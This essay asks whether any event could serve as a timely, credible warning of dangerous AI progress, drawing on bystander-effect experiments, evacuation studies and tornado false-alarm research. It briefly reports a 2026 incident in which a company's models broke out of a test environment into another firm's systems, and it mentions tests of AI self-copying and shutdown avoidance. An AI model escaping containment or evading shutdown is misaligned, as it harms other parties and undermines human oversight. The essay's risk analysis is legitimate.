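# Can There Be a Clear Warning Signal of Dangerous AI Progress?

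## What a warning signal has to do

Many of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think that more capable systems could do enormous harm, even causing human extinction. Others think the danger is remote or the evidence for it is weak. Much of the disagreement about policy is about when to act. Slowing AI development or regulating it heavily would have serious drawbacks, and people who doubt the danger would rather wait for better evidence before accepting them. Their position assumes that this evidence will arrive while there is still time to act. Could some event show, in time and beyond serious dispute, that AI progress has become dangerous?

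Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, opened the debate in 2017 with an essay arguing that there is "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Other writers have since argued that societies act on dangers without any single alarm, that accidents will give warning, that people can build an alarm in advance, or that alarms about AI are not credible.

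### Four demands on a signal

A warning signal has to track the danger and leave people time to act. People also have to believe it and know that others believe it too. An event can easily meet only some of these requirements.

A signal tracks a danger if it appears when the danger is present and not otherwise. Some signals have changed public opinion while tracking very little. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue by AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for lessons about AI, includes the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, among the events that fed opposition to genetically modified organisms. The catalogue rates Dolly's relevance to that issue as low and the harm as none. Opposition nevertheless rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, with mad cow disease, another event of low relevance, contributing to the shift. Neither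 event was much evidence about the merits of genetically modified crops.

Whether a warning signal makes people believe in the danger is a separate question, and some writers on AI risk focus on it almost exclusively. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that calls for an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, lists conditions for an event to provoke an effective response. Among other things, the event should be visceral, sudden and unexpected, and people should perceive AI as its cause, though the post says it is not critical whether AI really caused it. For readers who already accept the danger on other grounds, these conditions make sense as a test of whether an event would persuade people. But an event could meet them without being evidence about AI at all, so they are a poor test for anyone still trying to find out whether the danger exists.

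A warning signal may also change people's beliefs only partly. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, cites a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The question that divided them most was whether an evaluation group would find an AI system able to copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' probability of an AI catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but many people would not act on a 1% probability.

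Whether people know that others share their belief matters because many precautions are risky to take alone. A company that pauses while its rivals continue loses ground, and an official who raises the alarm alone risks her reputation. Both might act if they were confident that others would join them.

The time between a signal and the danger it warns of is its lead time. How much is enough depends on the response, since a company can stop a training run quickly but a treaty takes years. Even with the ozone hole, where the warning worked, governments concluded the Montreal Protocol, the agreement to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, in 1987, two years after the hole was discovered. Some of the evidence that sceptics ask for about AI might leave no lead time. One researcher said that an AI would have to take control of a data center to change their mind. *What convincing warning shot could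 help prevent extinction* comments that this would probably be too late.

The two requirements that are hardest to reconcile are that a signal come early enough to act on and that people believe it. An early sign tends to be ambiguous, because the dangerous AI does not yet exist and people can reasonably explain the sign away. Waiting for a sign that nobody can explain away uses up the time needed to respond. A satisfactory signal would have to be both early and convincing, and most positions in the debate differ over whether one can be.

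### Fire alarms, warning shots and thresholds

Writers on this subject use several overlapping terms, and, as AI Impacts observes, they use them inconsistently. Three of them need separating.

A fire alarm, in Yudkowsky's sense, makes it acceptable to act. Katja Grace (2021), replying to him, takes him to mean a development after which everyone knows that "freaking out about AGI is socially acceptable instead of embarrassing". On this reading, a development counts as a fire alarm because of its effect on people, even if it reveals nothing new about machines. Grace suggests that the physicist Stephen Hawking's declaration that AI was a problem was arguably more like a fire alarm than the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Hawking took responsibility for judging AI dangerous, so other people could cite him without having to defend a judgment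 of their own.

A warning shot is an incident in which an AI system causes or attempts harm on a scale that people survive, and so gives evidence of worse to come. EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a reference entry on an effective altruism site, defines the term much more narrowly, as a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of extinction by making people more worried about future catastrophes. Common usage is looser. For example, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) applies the term to a serious incident in July 2026, far short of a global catastrophe, in which the company's own models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

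A developer or government sets a capability threshold by choosing a level of ability and stating in advance what it will do if an AI system reaches that level. Grace describes a personal version of this, in which someone says he is not too worried about the smoke but will go outside if the alarm rings. This gives him a reason to leave later without looking very frightened now. A threshold is a decision about how to treat future evidence, and it can be made years before any evidence arrives.

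The same event can fall under all three headings or only one. A model might cross a threshold in a private test that harms nobody and that few people hear about. An incident might do real damage but leave experts arguing about whether AI was to blame. So predicting warning shots is compatible with denying that there will be a fire alarm, because the incidents might happen without settling the debate. Some definitions hide this possibility. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* counts a warning shot as convincing only if more than half of policy-makers then want to stop AI development. Under that definition, we can't ask whether convincing warning shots change policy-makers' minds, because an event that didn't would not qualify.

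It is also unclear what the signal should indicate. Yudkowsky's argument was mainly about signs that AGI is near, while the EA Forum entry describes a fire alarm as establishing that a technology is dangerous. Either could be true without the other. A system might match people at nearly every intellectual task and remain under reliable control, and a system well short of AGI might be able to attack important computer networks. OpenAI presents the July 2026 incident as evidence that AI agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed, but we can infer little from it about how far off AGI is. The appropriate responses also differ. Someone who learns that AGI is five years away has a reason to prepare, but would need some further belief about what AGI will do before concluding that anyone should stop developing it.

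### Common knowledge

Yudkowsky's fire alarm depends on common knowledge, an idea from philosophy and game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) introduces it with a class whose students have each heard, separately, that the instructor will be late. Each student may think that she alone knows. If one of them then announces it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

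An example with invented numbers shows why this can matter more than the strength of the evidence. Several people are sitting in a room that may be dangerous. If the danger is real, each person who stays suffers 100 units of harm. Leaving avoids the danger, but a person who walks out alone suffers 10 units from embarrassment, and a person who walks out with everybody else suffers 1 unit from the interruption.

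Suppose each person privately puts the chance of danger at 5%. The expected loss from staying is 5% of 100, or 5. A person who expects the others to remain seated would lose 10 by leaving alone, so they stay. The others reason the same way, so the whole room stays, although each person would have lost only 1 if they had all left together.

On a different occasion, nobody has noticed anything when a bell rings. Everyone can hear it and knows that the others can too, but it indicates only a 2% chance of danger. The expected loss from staying is 2. A person who expects the others to leave would lose only 1 by leaving, so they leave. Although the evidence is weaker than before, everyone leaves because the bell has reduced the loss from leaving from 10 to 1.

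An alarm works only if people expect others to obey it. The bell reduces the downside of leaving only when others leave too, so a person who hears it but expects everyone else to ignore it still compares 2 with 10 and stays in her chair. Everyone leaving and everyone staying are both stable outcomes, because in either case no one would gain by acting differently on her own, and the bell alone does not determine which happens.

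The same numbers determine how strongly they must expect the others to leave. If the others move as a group and leave with probability q, then leaving means a loss of 1 with probability q and 10 otherwise, for an expected loss of 10 − 9q. The expected loss from staying is 100p, where p is the chance of danger. Leaving is better when q is greater than (10 − 100p)/9.

| Chance of danger | Expected loss from staying | Confidence in the others' leaving that a person needs before she leaves |
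|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | No confidence is enough |
| 2% | 2 | More than 89% |
| 5% | 5 | More than 56% |
| 12% | 12 | None; she leaves even if alone |

Acting on the bell at 2% thus requires more trust in other people than acting on the private worry at 5% did. When the bell works, it is because people have learned what a bell means and have seen others respond to one. Between 1% and 10%, the outcome depends on what people expect others to do. Above 10%, those expectations no longer matter, but evidence that strong may come with very little time left to act.

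Game theorists have studied the same problem in settings closer to politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Michael Chwe in which each person will join a revolt only if enough others do. Two people who will each revolt only if the other does, and who know this about each other, may both revolt or both stay home. Chwe's model assumes that the outcome with the most revolt occurs. Making the same assumption about an AI warning would take for granted much of what is in question, namely that people would act on it together.

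The model is more useful for showing what people need to know about one another before they act. In one example, four people are each willing to revolt if at least three take part, and each is in touch with two of the others, so that their connections form a square. Each knows that enough of them are willing for a revolt to succeed, but nobody revolts because nobody knows that the others know this. If three of the four are all in touch with one another, those three revolt. By the same reasoning, many AI researchers could be privately worried, and each could even know that several colleagues were worried, without any of them having enough assurance to act.

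Taken literally, common knowledge requires an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, and the philosopher Harvey Lederman has argued that people never attain it. An alarm could still work without it. The encyclopedia entry shows that people can sometimes coordinate through common p-belief, a weaker condition in which they hold the relevant beliefs about the world and about each other with at least some probability p. In the example, the people in the room needed 89% confidence, not certainty. A more practical difficulty is that a public event fails to produce common knowledge if some people miss it or suspect that others could not understand it or draw the right conclusion. That suspicion would often be reasonable if the event were a technical result about an AI model.

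Grace considers a similar example, in which common knowledge of a 1% risk moves people more than a private estimate of 5% that their friends might mistake for almost nothing. She accepts that the reasoning is coherent but doubts that it describes real fire alarms, partly because hardly anyone knows what probability of fire a ringing alarm implies. Her objection seems right about the numbers, but it does not affect the more limited point that a signal's strength as evidence differs from its power to move a group.

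The example also simplifies by holding each person's private estimate of the danger fixed. In practice, people look at one another to judge how worried they should be. This can produce what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately doubt or worry, but each takes the others' calm as a sign that they do not. Seeing the others calm makes each person think they will stay, and also lowers her own estimate of the danger. If seeing her neighbours calm lowers that estimate from 5% to 3%, the confidence she needs that they will leave rises from 56% to 78%. Psychologists have observed something close to this in the laboratory, with students in a room that slowly filled with smoke.

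## Why people in groups ignore signs of danger

Yudkowsky took his image of people sitting still in a smoky room from an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They began studying emergencies after the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. The *New York Times* reported that at least 38 witnesses had watched the attack and none had intervened. Later researchers have questioned that account, but Latané and Darley's experiments do not depend on it.

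### The smoke-filled room

In the smoke experiment from *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) invited male students to an interview about life at an urban university. Each student filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, and after a few minutes smoke began to come through a vent in the wall. It eventually obscured the view across the room. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror and stopped the session if no one reported the smoke within six minutes.

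Some students waited alone. Others waited with two actors, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. In a third condition, three real students waited together.

| Who was in the room | Number tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 students | 18 reported the smoke (75%) |
| One student and two passive actors | 10 students | 1 reported it (10%) |
| Three real students | 24 students in 8 groups | Someone reported it in 3 groups (38%) |

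The students who waited alone also reported the smoke sooner. Half of them did so within two minutes of noticing it. Of the 24 students who waited in threes, only one reported it within the first four minutes, by which time the room was becoming unpleasant.

The result for the groups of three is worse than it looks, because any of the three students could have reported the smoke. A student alone had a 75% chance of reporting it. If each student in a group had been as likely to report it, all three would have stayed silent only about 1.6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), and someone would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups, or practically all eight. Only 38% of groups produced a report, which implies that each student in a group had about a 15% chance of reporting.

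The gap between 98% and 38% is far too large to be luck, so being with others clearly made each student less likely to act. If the gap between 75% and 38% is also real, a room with three people in it is less safe than a room with one, which is more alarming. But the evidence for this is weaker because it comes from only eight groups. If two more of them had reported, the figure would have risen from 38% to 63%.

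Students in groups were slower even to notice the smoke. Most of those who waited alone noticed it within five seconds, while the typical student in a group took about 20. Latané and Darley attributed this to manners, since people tend not to look around a room when they are with strangers. A delay of 15 seconds can't account for six minutes of inaction, but it shows that some of the group's effect comes before any judgment about danger.

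Afterwards, the students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided that it was not from a fire, and Grace points out that they were right. Some took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and some for smog that the experimenters had added to simulate a city. Two suggested that it was "truth gas", meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. They also said that they had paid little attention to the other people in the room, which is hard to reconcile with the results.

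### The seizure on the intercom

In the smoke experiment, the students could see one another and knew they could be seen. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) instead put each subject, usually a female student at New York University, alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss personal problems anonymously with other students. The other students' voices were recordings. In one recording, a man mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to stammer, choke and beg for help.

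Only one microphone worked at a time, so the subject could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. Darley and Latané varied how many other listeners she thought there were, and timed how long she took to leave her room and tell the assistant at the end of the corridor.

Of the subjects who believed that they alone could hear the seizure, 85% went for help before the victim's microphone cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. All the subjects who thought they were alone eventually responded, but only 62% of those who thought four others were listening did. Every subject who went for help did so within three minutes.

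The subjects who stayed put were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and when the experimenter came in, they asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these subjects were still deciding whether to help.

The victim was more likely to get help than the individual figures suggest. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of responding, at least one responds 84% of the time. For two listeners at 62% each, the figure is 86%. A single listener responded 85% of the time, so by the time the victim fell silent, the chance that someone had responded was about the same for all three group sizes. Larger groups were slower to respond, though. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a victim with one listener would have had about a 50% chance of having received help, and a victim with five would have had no chance.

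In the smoke-filled room, by contrast, extra people did not make up for each other's reluctance. The difference suggests that knowing about other bystanders makes each person hold back, while watching them stay calm can leave the whole group worse off. The comparison is loose, because the two emergencies differed in other ways and both experiments were small. But *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, cites a reanalysis by the psychologist Daniel Stalder that points the same way. Stalder found that larger groups were more likely to help in experiments that separated the bystanders but told them about each other.

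### Three explanations

Psychologists have three main explanations for this behaviour, and writers on AI often run them together.

Diffusion of responsibility is the idea that witnesses share the duty to act and the blame for failing to, so each bears less of both than a lone witness would. A witness can also tell herself that someone else has probably called for help already. Both effects require only that she know other people are there. The idea fits the seizure experiment well, with one exception. In one variation, the other supposed listener was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward. A simple version of the theory predicts that subjects would leave the problem to him, but all five went for help. Darley and Latané explained this by saying that anybody is qualified to fetch the experimenter, but five subjects are too few to settle the matter.

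Social influence on interpretation is a different process. A person who isn't sure what smoke from a vent means looks at the others to find out. If they are all doing the same without showing concern, each can mistake the others' apparent calm for a sign that nothing is wrong, which is called pluralistic ignorance. This process requires people to see one another.

Fear of judgment is the embarrassment that kept people in their seats in the earlier example with invented numbers. People can feel it even when they judge the danger correctly, but only if others can see what they do.

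Fear of judgment can't explain the results of the seizure experiment by itself. Darley and Latané say that subjects did worry about making fools of themselves by overreacting. But a subject who left her room reported to the same assistant in every condition, so she risked the same embarrassment there whether she thought that nobody else was listening or that four other people were. The other listeners could not see whether she had left. She may have worried that they would find out later, but this seems too weak to explain why reporting fell from 85% to 31%. Darley and Latané's explanation is that the presence of others reduced the guilt of doing nothing, while the risk of looking foolish remained. The two pressures were then more evenly balanced, so more subjects were unable to decide what to do.

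The smoke experiment is harder to interpret because its subjects could both see the others and be seen by them. Yudkowsky calls the result pluralistic ignorance and stresses people's wish not to look panicky. Grace notes that the psychologists leaned towards the view that people fail to recognize something as dangerous when those around them are relaxed. The students' stories about steam and smog support the psychologists' view if we take them at face value, but we would also expect such stories from people who had been too embarrassed to move and wanted a better reason for staying.

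The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Making one named person responsible for raising the alarm counters diffusion of responsibility, but it doesn't help someone who believes the smoke is steam. That person needs to learn what the others concluded before they looked at each other. Someone who is only embarrassed needs an excuse, which Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm provides.

Asking people whether the group affects them is unlikely to reveal which process is at work. In the seizure experiment too, subjects in the larger groups said they knew others were listening but that this had not affected what they did. An AI researcher who says her colleagues' calm does not affect her may be just as sincere and mistaken.

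### What later research found

Later studies have replicated the basic finding. *Bystander Effect* (2019), an article on the history of this research, quotes a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida of more than 50 studies, which concluded that the effect had "withstood the tests of time and replication". Latané was reviewing his own idea, but Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, who had no such stake, reached a similar conclusion in *The Bystander-Effect* (2011). They combined 105 separate results from more than 7,700 participants, from the 1960s to 2010, and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations.

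That is a small to medium effect. If half of all people would help when alone, a reduction of 0.35 standard deviations means that roughly 36% would help when others were present. On the same scale, the fall from 75% to 10% in the smoke experiment is about 2 standard deviations, more than five times the average effect. Chance probably explains some of the difference, since only ten students sat with the actors. Using actors who were told to do nothing probably also enlarged the effect, because Fischer and colleagues found a weaker one when the other bystanders were real participants. The smoke experiment is the most famous demonstration of the effect, but its result is unusually large, so anyone who uses its percentages to predict how the public will respond to AI is likely to overestimate the problem.

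The effect was also weaker in situations that people perceived as dangerous. In one experiment by Peter Fischer and others, summarised by the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was slight, 50% of people who were alone went to help her, against 6% of people in company. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. People in company were almost seven times as likely to help when the man was large as when he was slight, so being alone made little difference in the more dangerous situation.

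Fischer and colleagues' summary of their meta-analysis says that danger weakened the bystander effect, and that the effect disappeared or reversed in certain dangerous emergencies. Some later descriptions make stronger claims and are less reliable than that summary. Levine (2025), in *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of research that uses digital records of behaviour, says the meta-analysis showed that the effect "did not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies" and could even reverse. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* describes the meta-analysis in much the same way.

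Fischer and colleagues favour the explanation that danger helps people act because they recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, and the resulting arousal pushes them to respond. If so, the danger has to be obvious, which could explain why the students stayed in the smoke even though a building fire is dangerous. A large man attacking a woman is easy to interpret as an emergency. Smoke from a vent might mean death or a faulty air conditioner, and students who had settled on the air conditioner would not have felt the arousal. Most signs of danger from AI so far are similarly hard to interpret, even though the possible harm is very large.

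Fischer and colleagues also found that the presence of other bystanders reduced helping less when they could physically support someone who intervened, or when they were not strangers. This suggests that people are more likely to act when the others present look like potential allies rather than just an audience. AI researchers at the same company know each other and could act together, so in this respect they are better placed than Latané and Darley's students.

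### Street fights and the number of helpers

Laboratory emergencies are artificial, but Philpot and colleagues have since studied real ones, using surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. The conflicts ranged from heated arguments to serious violence. Bystanders counted as intervening if they made calming gestures, blocked or pulled away an aggressor, or consoled or helped a victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and on average 3.76 did. The rates in the three cities did not differ significantly. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would help by 10% (95% confidence interval 3% to 18%).

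Earlier estimates were lower and varied widely. Philpot and colleagues cite one study of case files in which a bystander tried to mediate in 10.8% of disputes, another that found 73.8%, and observers in bars who saw calming interventions in 26% to 40% of assaults. Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) gives one reason to trust the cameras over the police files: the police may never hear of a fight that bystanders calmed. The camera figure has its own weaknesses. The researchers used a generous definition of intervention, although they could not count spoken appeals because the footage had no sound. The footage came from nightlife and business districts, and the researchers counted everyone except the two people in conflict as a bystander, including any friends.

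Philpot and colleagues say explicitly that they did not test whether a person is less likely to help in company than alone, although reports of their study sometimes present it as a refutation of the bystander effect. Their figures are compatible with considerable individual reluctance. An average of about 16 bystanders watched each conflict, and more than three-quarters of them did nothing that the researchers counted as intervening. If 16 people act independently and each has only a 14% chance of intervening, someone will intervene in 91% of cases. That 14% is close to the 15% chance that each student in the groups of three would report the smoke. The calculation is crude, because bystanders influence each other and the crowds varied in size, but it shows that with the same level of individual reluctance, a group of three could fail to report smoke while victims in front of a street crowd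 nearly always get help.

How much the inhibition matters therefore depends on how many people have to act. One person can pull two men apart or tell a receptionist about smoke, so for these tasks a large crowd may be safer than a small one, even if most of it does nothing. The same is true of some warnings about AI, since a single employee can disclose a dangerous test result. But regulating a technology, or getting several rival companies to slow down, requires agreement among many people, which a few brave individuals can't produce alone. In these cases the typical person's reluctance matters more than the chance that somebody speaks up, and the camera study is much less reassuring.

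Levine describes a systematic review of how people behave in emergencies, which found that panic was rare. People most often helped others, looked for shelter or information, and moved together. So people who keep quiet about a danger to avoid causing a panic are usually trying to prevent something that wouldn't happen.

### When calm is a good sign

Other people's calm can be good evidence that there is no danger, and a person who ignores it will raise many false alarms. The word "inhibition" can therefore mislead, because it implies that the lone student was right and the group was wrong.

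Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance that the smoke is dangerous, then sees two other people look at it and go back to work. Suppose also that a person would stay calm 90% of the time if the smoke were harmless and 30% of the time if it were dangerous. Seeing one person stay calm should lower the student's estimate to about 4%, and seeing two should lower it to about 1%. A group that reasons this way will be calmer than its members would be separately, and it will usually be right.

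The reasoning fails if the neighbours have not formed their own opinions. If they are calm because they are waiting to see what he does, they would look just as calm in a fire, and he should still think the chance of a fire is 10%. He cannot tell by watching them whether they have formed opinions or are waiting, so he would have to ask what they made of the smoke, preferably before they looked at each other.

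A group that correctly judges a danger to be unlikely may still be wrong not to act. Reporting the smoke took only a short walk and a moment of awkwardness, so it was worth doing even if the chance of danger was 1%. The defence of the silent groups is stronger when acting would require a large sacrifice, as halting AI development would, because a modest fall in the estimated danger could then change the right decision. A sceptic about AI risk can reasonably say that many competent people have examined the arguments and remained calm. The weight this deserves depends on how many of them examined the arguments independently.

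### From minutes to decades

The students in the smoke experiment had six minutes to react, and during that time only the thickness of the smoke changed. People debating a slow danger have years to collect evidence, consult experts and argue. Grace expects social inhibition to slow this process but not stop it, and nothing in the experiments contradicts her. The subjects of the seizure experiment also could not talk to each other, and Darley and Latané thought that communication might have counteracted the diffusion of responsibility.

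Climate change tests whether time and open discussion cure pluralistic ignorance. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*, asked Americans how many of their fellow citizens supported major climate policies. The average guess was between 37% and 43%, while actual support was between 66% and 80%. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that only 43% of others would.

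These errors persisted after decades of public argument and many opinion polls, so time alone does not remove them. They differ slightly from the students' mistake because the surveys concerned support for action, which people can misjudge even when they know how worried others are. Respondents may also have exaggerated their own generosity, which would inflate the gap in the global survey. And we cannot infer from a gap between beliefs and reality how much more people would do if they knew the truth.

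A survey looking for the same pattern among AI researchers would have to ask each of them both how worried she is and how worried she thinks her colleagues are. If researchers consistently underestimated each other's concern, publishing the results might be enough to move some of them to act. If their guesses were accurate, the field's calm would reflect what its members think, and a public signal that only revealed their opinions would change little. Even this survey would miss researchers whose own estimates of the danger have already fallen to match their colleagues' mood. They would say in private that they aren't worried, as would a student who has persuaded himself that the smoke is steam.

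## What makes people act on an alarm

Grace doubts the assumption behind Yudkowsky's comparison, that a fire alarm would have got the students out of the smoky room. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rang, and the people sitting with passive actors still didn't leave. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and quite a few assumed that someone would lead them out if it was important. Such films are weak evidence because viewers see only what the makers chose to show, but researchers who study evacuations have found similar hesitation.

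### The minutes before people leave

Proulx (1994), in *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm*, filmed drills in four apartment buildings with about 100 apartments each. A memo had told the occupants to expect a drill that week, and the printed safety instructions told everyone to leave or move to a place of refuge. Individual occupants took from 30 seconds to more than 24 minutes to start evacuating. Most of those who heard the alarm started about two and a half minutes after it began to ring.

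People can be slow to leave even in a real emergency. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005), a study for the US government of the World Trade Center evacuation on September 11, 2001, drew partly on telephone interviews with 803 randomly chosen survivors. In the north tower, which the first plane hit, half of the survivors from the lower and middle floors had left their floor within three minutes. Among survivors from floors closer to the impact, the median was five minutes, and a quarter took ten minutes or more.

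People whose building had just shaken from an airliner's impact took about as long to leave as people who were expecting a drill. The comparison is rough because the survivors estimated their times long afterwards, but it suggests that doubt about whether anything was wrong explains only part of the delay.

Of the north tower survivors who gave accounts, 70% said they talked to others before leaving, 46% gathered their belongings, 30% helped someone and 28% looked for more information. Of those who looked for information, 43% could not find what they wanted. In Averill and colleagues' statistical model of the delay, people who encountered smoke, fire or damage were more likely to seek information, those who sought information were more likely to make preparations, and the preparations delayed them. Stronger signs of danger were therefore associated with longer delays, perhaps partly because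 the people who saw the worst damage also had injured colleagues to help.

Conversation also prompted people to leave. When survivors were asked for the one reason they began to leave, 23% of those in the north tower and 32% in the south said that someone had told them to or that friends or co-workers were going. The students in the smoke experiment mostly watched strangers in silence, but office workers who knew each other could ask what the others thought, and many left because of what they heard.

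### Bells, voices and wardens

People are unlikely to act on an alarm unless they know what it means. In a study that National Research Council Canada reported in 2001, researchers played six recorded signals to 307 people in places such as shopping centres, libraries and airports. One was the temporal-three pattern, which an international standard defines as an unequivocal instruction to evacuate immediately. Although 71% said they had heard it before, only 6% identified it as a fire or evacuation alarm. People usually associated it with household sounds such as a busy telephone line or an alarm clock, and they rated it the least urgent of the six. Only 50% identified even an ordinary fire bell.

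The standard had defined what the signal meant, but the public had not learned it. The researchers concluded that people would always need staff or a spoken message to confirm an alarm, even if they recognised the sound. This conclusion goes beyond what they measured, since nobody in the study had to decide whether to leave a building, but it fits the delays in Proulx's drills.

We can't learn much about alarm bells from the World Trade Center attack. It damaged the alarm system, and only 14% of survivors in the north tower and 10% in the south heard an alarm. Many of those who did were already leaving.

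The spoken messages that morning had more influence, some of it harmful. At 9:00, about 13 minutes after the first plane struck, an announcement over the south tower's loudspeakers told people that the building was secure and that they should return to their offices. Two minutes later, a second announcement said that people might wish to leave if conditions on their floor warranted it. The second plane hit within a minute. Of the south tower's survivors, 54% got information from the loudspeakers. Many ignored the first message, but some obeyed it. One person left the stairs, took an elevator back up to an office and was on the phone assuring a spouse that everything was fine when the plane struck. Averill and colleagues could interview only survivors, so nobody knows how many people died because they went back.

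Floor wardens, employees with a duty to direct their colleagues in an emergency, have an advantage over bells and loudspeakers because people can question them. One warden in the south tower told people to ignore the announcement and leave anyway. But among survivors who got help before leaving, only 12% in each tower named a warden, while about half named a co-worker. The job could also be dangerous. In longer interviews with 66 people from the south tower, eight said they had stayed until the plane hit, and five of them were wardens or company leaders.

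### The Woolworths fire

In May 1979, a fire at the Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, and it has become a standard story about ignoring alarms. In the popular version, which the encyclopedia article *Woolworths Manchester fire* repeats, customers in the restaurant refused to leave despite alarms, requests from staff and visible smoke, and some kept queuing at an abandoned till. Grace came across the claim that the victims had not wanted to leave before paying, but was unsure how well supported it was.

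The speed of the fire is a reason to doubt that the victims were unusually stubborn. Foster writes in *Fire at Woolworths Manchester, 8 May 1979* that a contractor noticed flames among stored furniture on the second floor at 1:25 p.m. Once the furniture was burning, smoke filled the top two metres of the entire floor, including the restaurant, within about two minutes. Foster says the evacuation was already under way. Nine customers collapsed and died very close to a fire escape, and an employee died nearby. The Fire Industry Association attributes the deaths to smoke that hid the escape routes and overcame people. The Fire Brigades Union says about 500 customers were in the store, so nearly all of them got out, some with firefighters' help.

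Both versions may be partly true, since people could have lingered over lunch and still been on their way out when the smoke reached them. Foster investigated the fire for Woolworths' insurers, who had an interest in showing that the staff responded promptly. It is also unclear when the alarm rang, and the best source Grace could find was a slide presentation, according to which it rang for four minutes at some point. But a delay of two and a half minutes, which was normal in the apartment drills, could have killed someone in that restaurant. The fire is better evidence that ordinary hesitation can be fatal than that people defied an alarm.

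### What makes a warning believable

People judge a warning partly by its source and by whether other sources agree. In the south tower the sources conflicted. At 8:49 the Port Authority police told a caller there to get everybody out immediately, 11 minutes before the loudspeakers told people to go back. One survivor ignored the loudspeakers because the 1993 bombing of the same buildings had taught them not to trust the Port Authority's announcements. This distrust helped because the message was wrong, but the survivor would have distrusted a correct warning just as much. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends that agencies be transparent to reduce scepticism about both their messages and themselves.

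A believable warning may still be useless if it doesn't help people decide what to do. Two minutes after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, a caller on the 78th floor of the north tower asked the police whether to evacuate. They told him to leave right away, and he asked which stairs to take. During a mass shooting in Nova Scotia in 2020, people at risk needed to know that the killer was driving a replica police car. The police posted messages on Twitter that reached a limited audience, and they did not clearly describe the car until near the end of the 13-hour rampage, according to CTV News' *RCMP claims that emergency alerts cause public panic are unfounded*.

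The police had not issued a public alert. Officers told the inquiry that an alert would have caused a "frantic panic" and put them in danger. Experts on alert systems replied that such fears are mostly unfounded, which fits the evidence that panic in emergencies is rare. Fire researchers had made a similar complaint decades earlier in *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency: Why Not Tell People The Truth?* (Proulx and Sime, 1991), which reported on evacuation trials for the operator of Newcastle's underground stations. An alarm can fail because the people in charge of it fear how the public will respond, even if the public would have responded well.

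### False alarms

Forecasters worry that people who hear too many false alarms will stop responding. Tornado warnings in the United States are a good test of this because about 75% of them are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, a 2009 paper by the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter, used differences in false-alarm rates across the country to help explain tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 onwards. They concluded that a higher recent false-alarm rate in an area "significantly increases tornado fatalities and injuries", as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The UCL Warning Research Centre also says that warnings become less effective over time at getting people to act when the false-alarm rate is high.

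Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which draws on four surveys that asked a total of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States how they responded to tornado warnings. Neither the actual false-alarm rate in a person's county nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether that person took protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the real one. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter, and so were those who thought the warnings were more accurate. Perhaps both groups included more people who pay attention to tornadoes.

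The study of deaths and injuries used more reliable data than the one based on people's reports of their own behaviour. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a statistical model can't adjust for all of them. The surveys also cast doubt on the cry-wolf explanation. If residents don't know their local false-alarm rate, it is less likely to change what they do, although they might still react to the false alarms they remember. Overall, false alarms probably weaken the response somewhat, but the evidence does not show that people ignore warnings once most of them are false.

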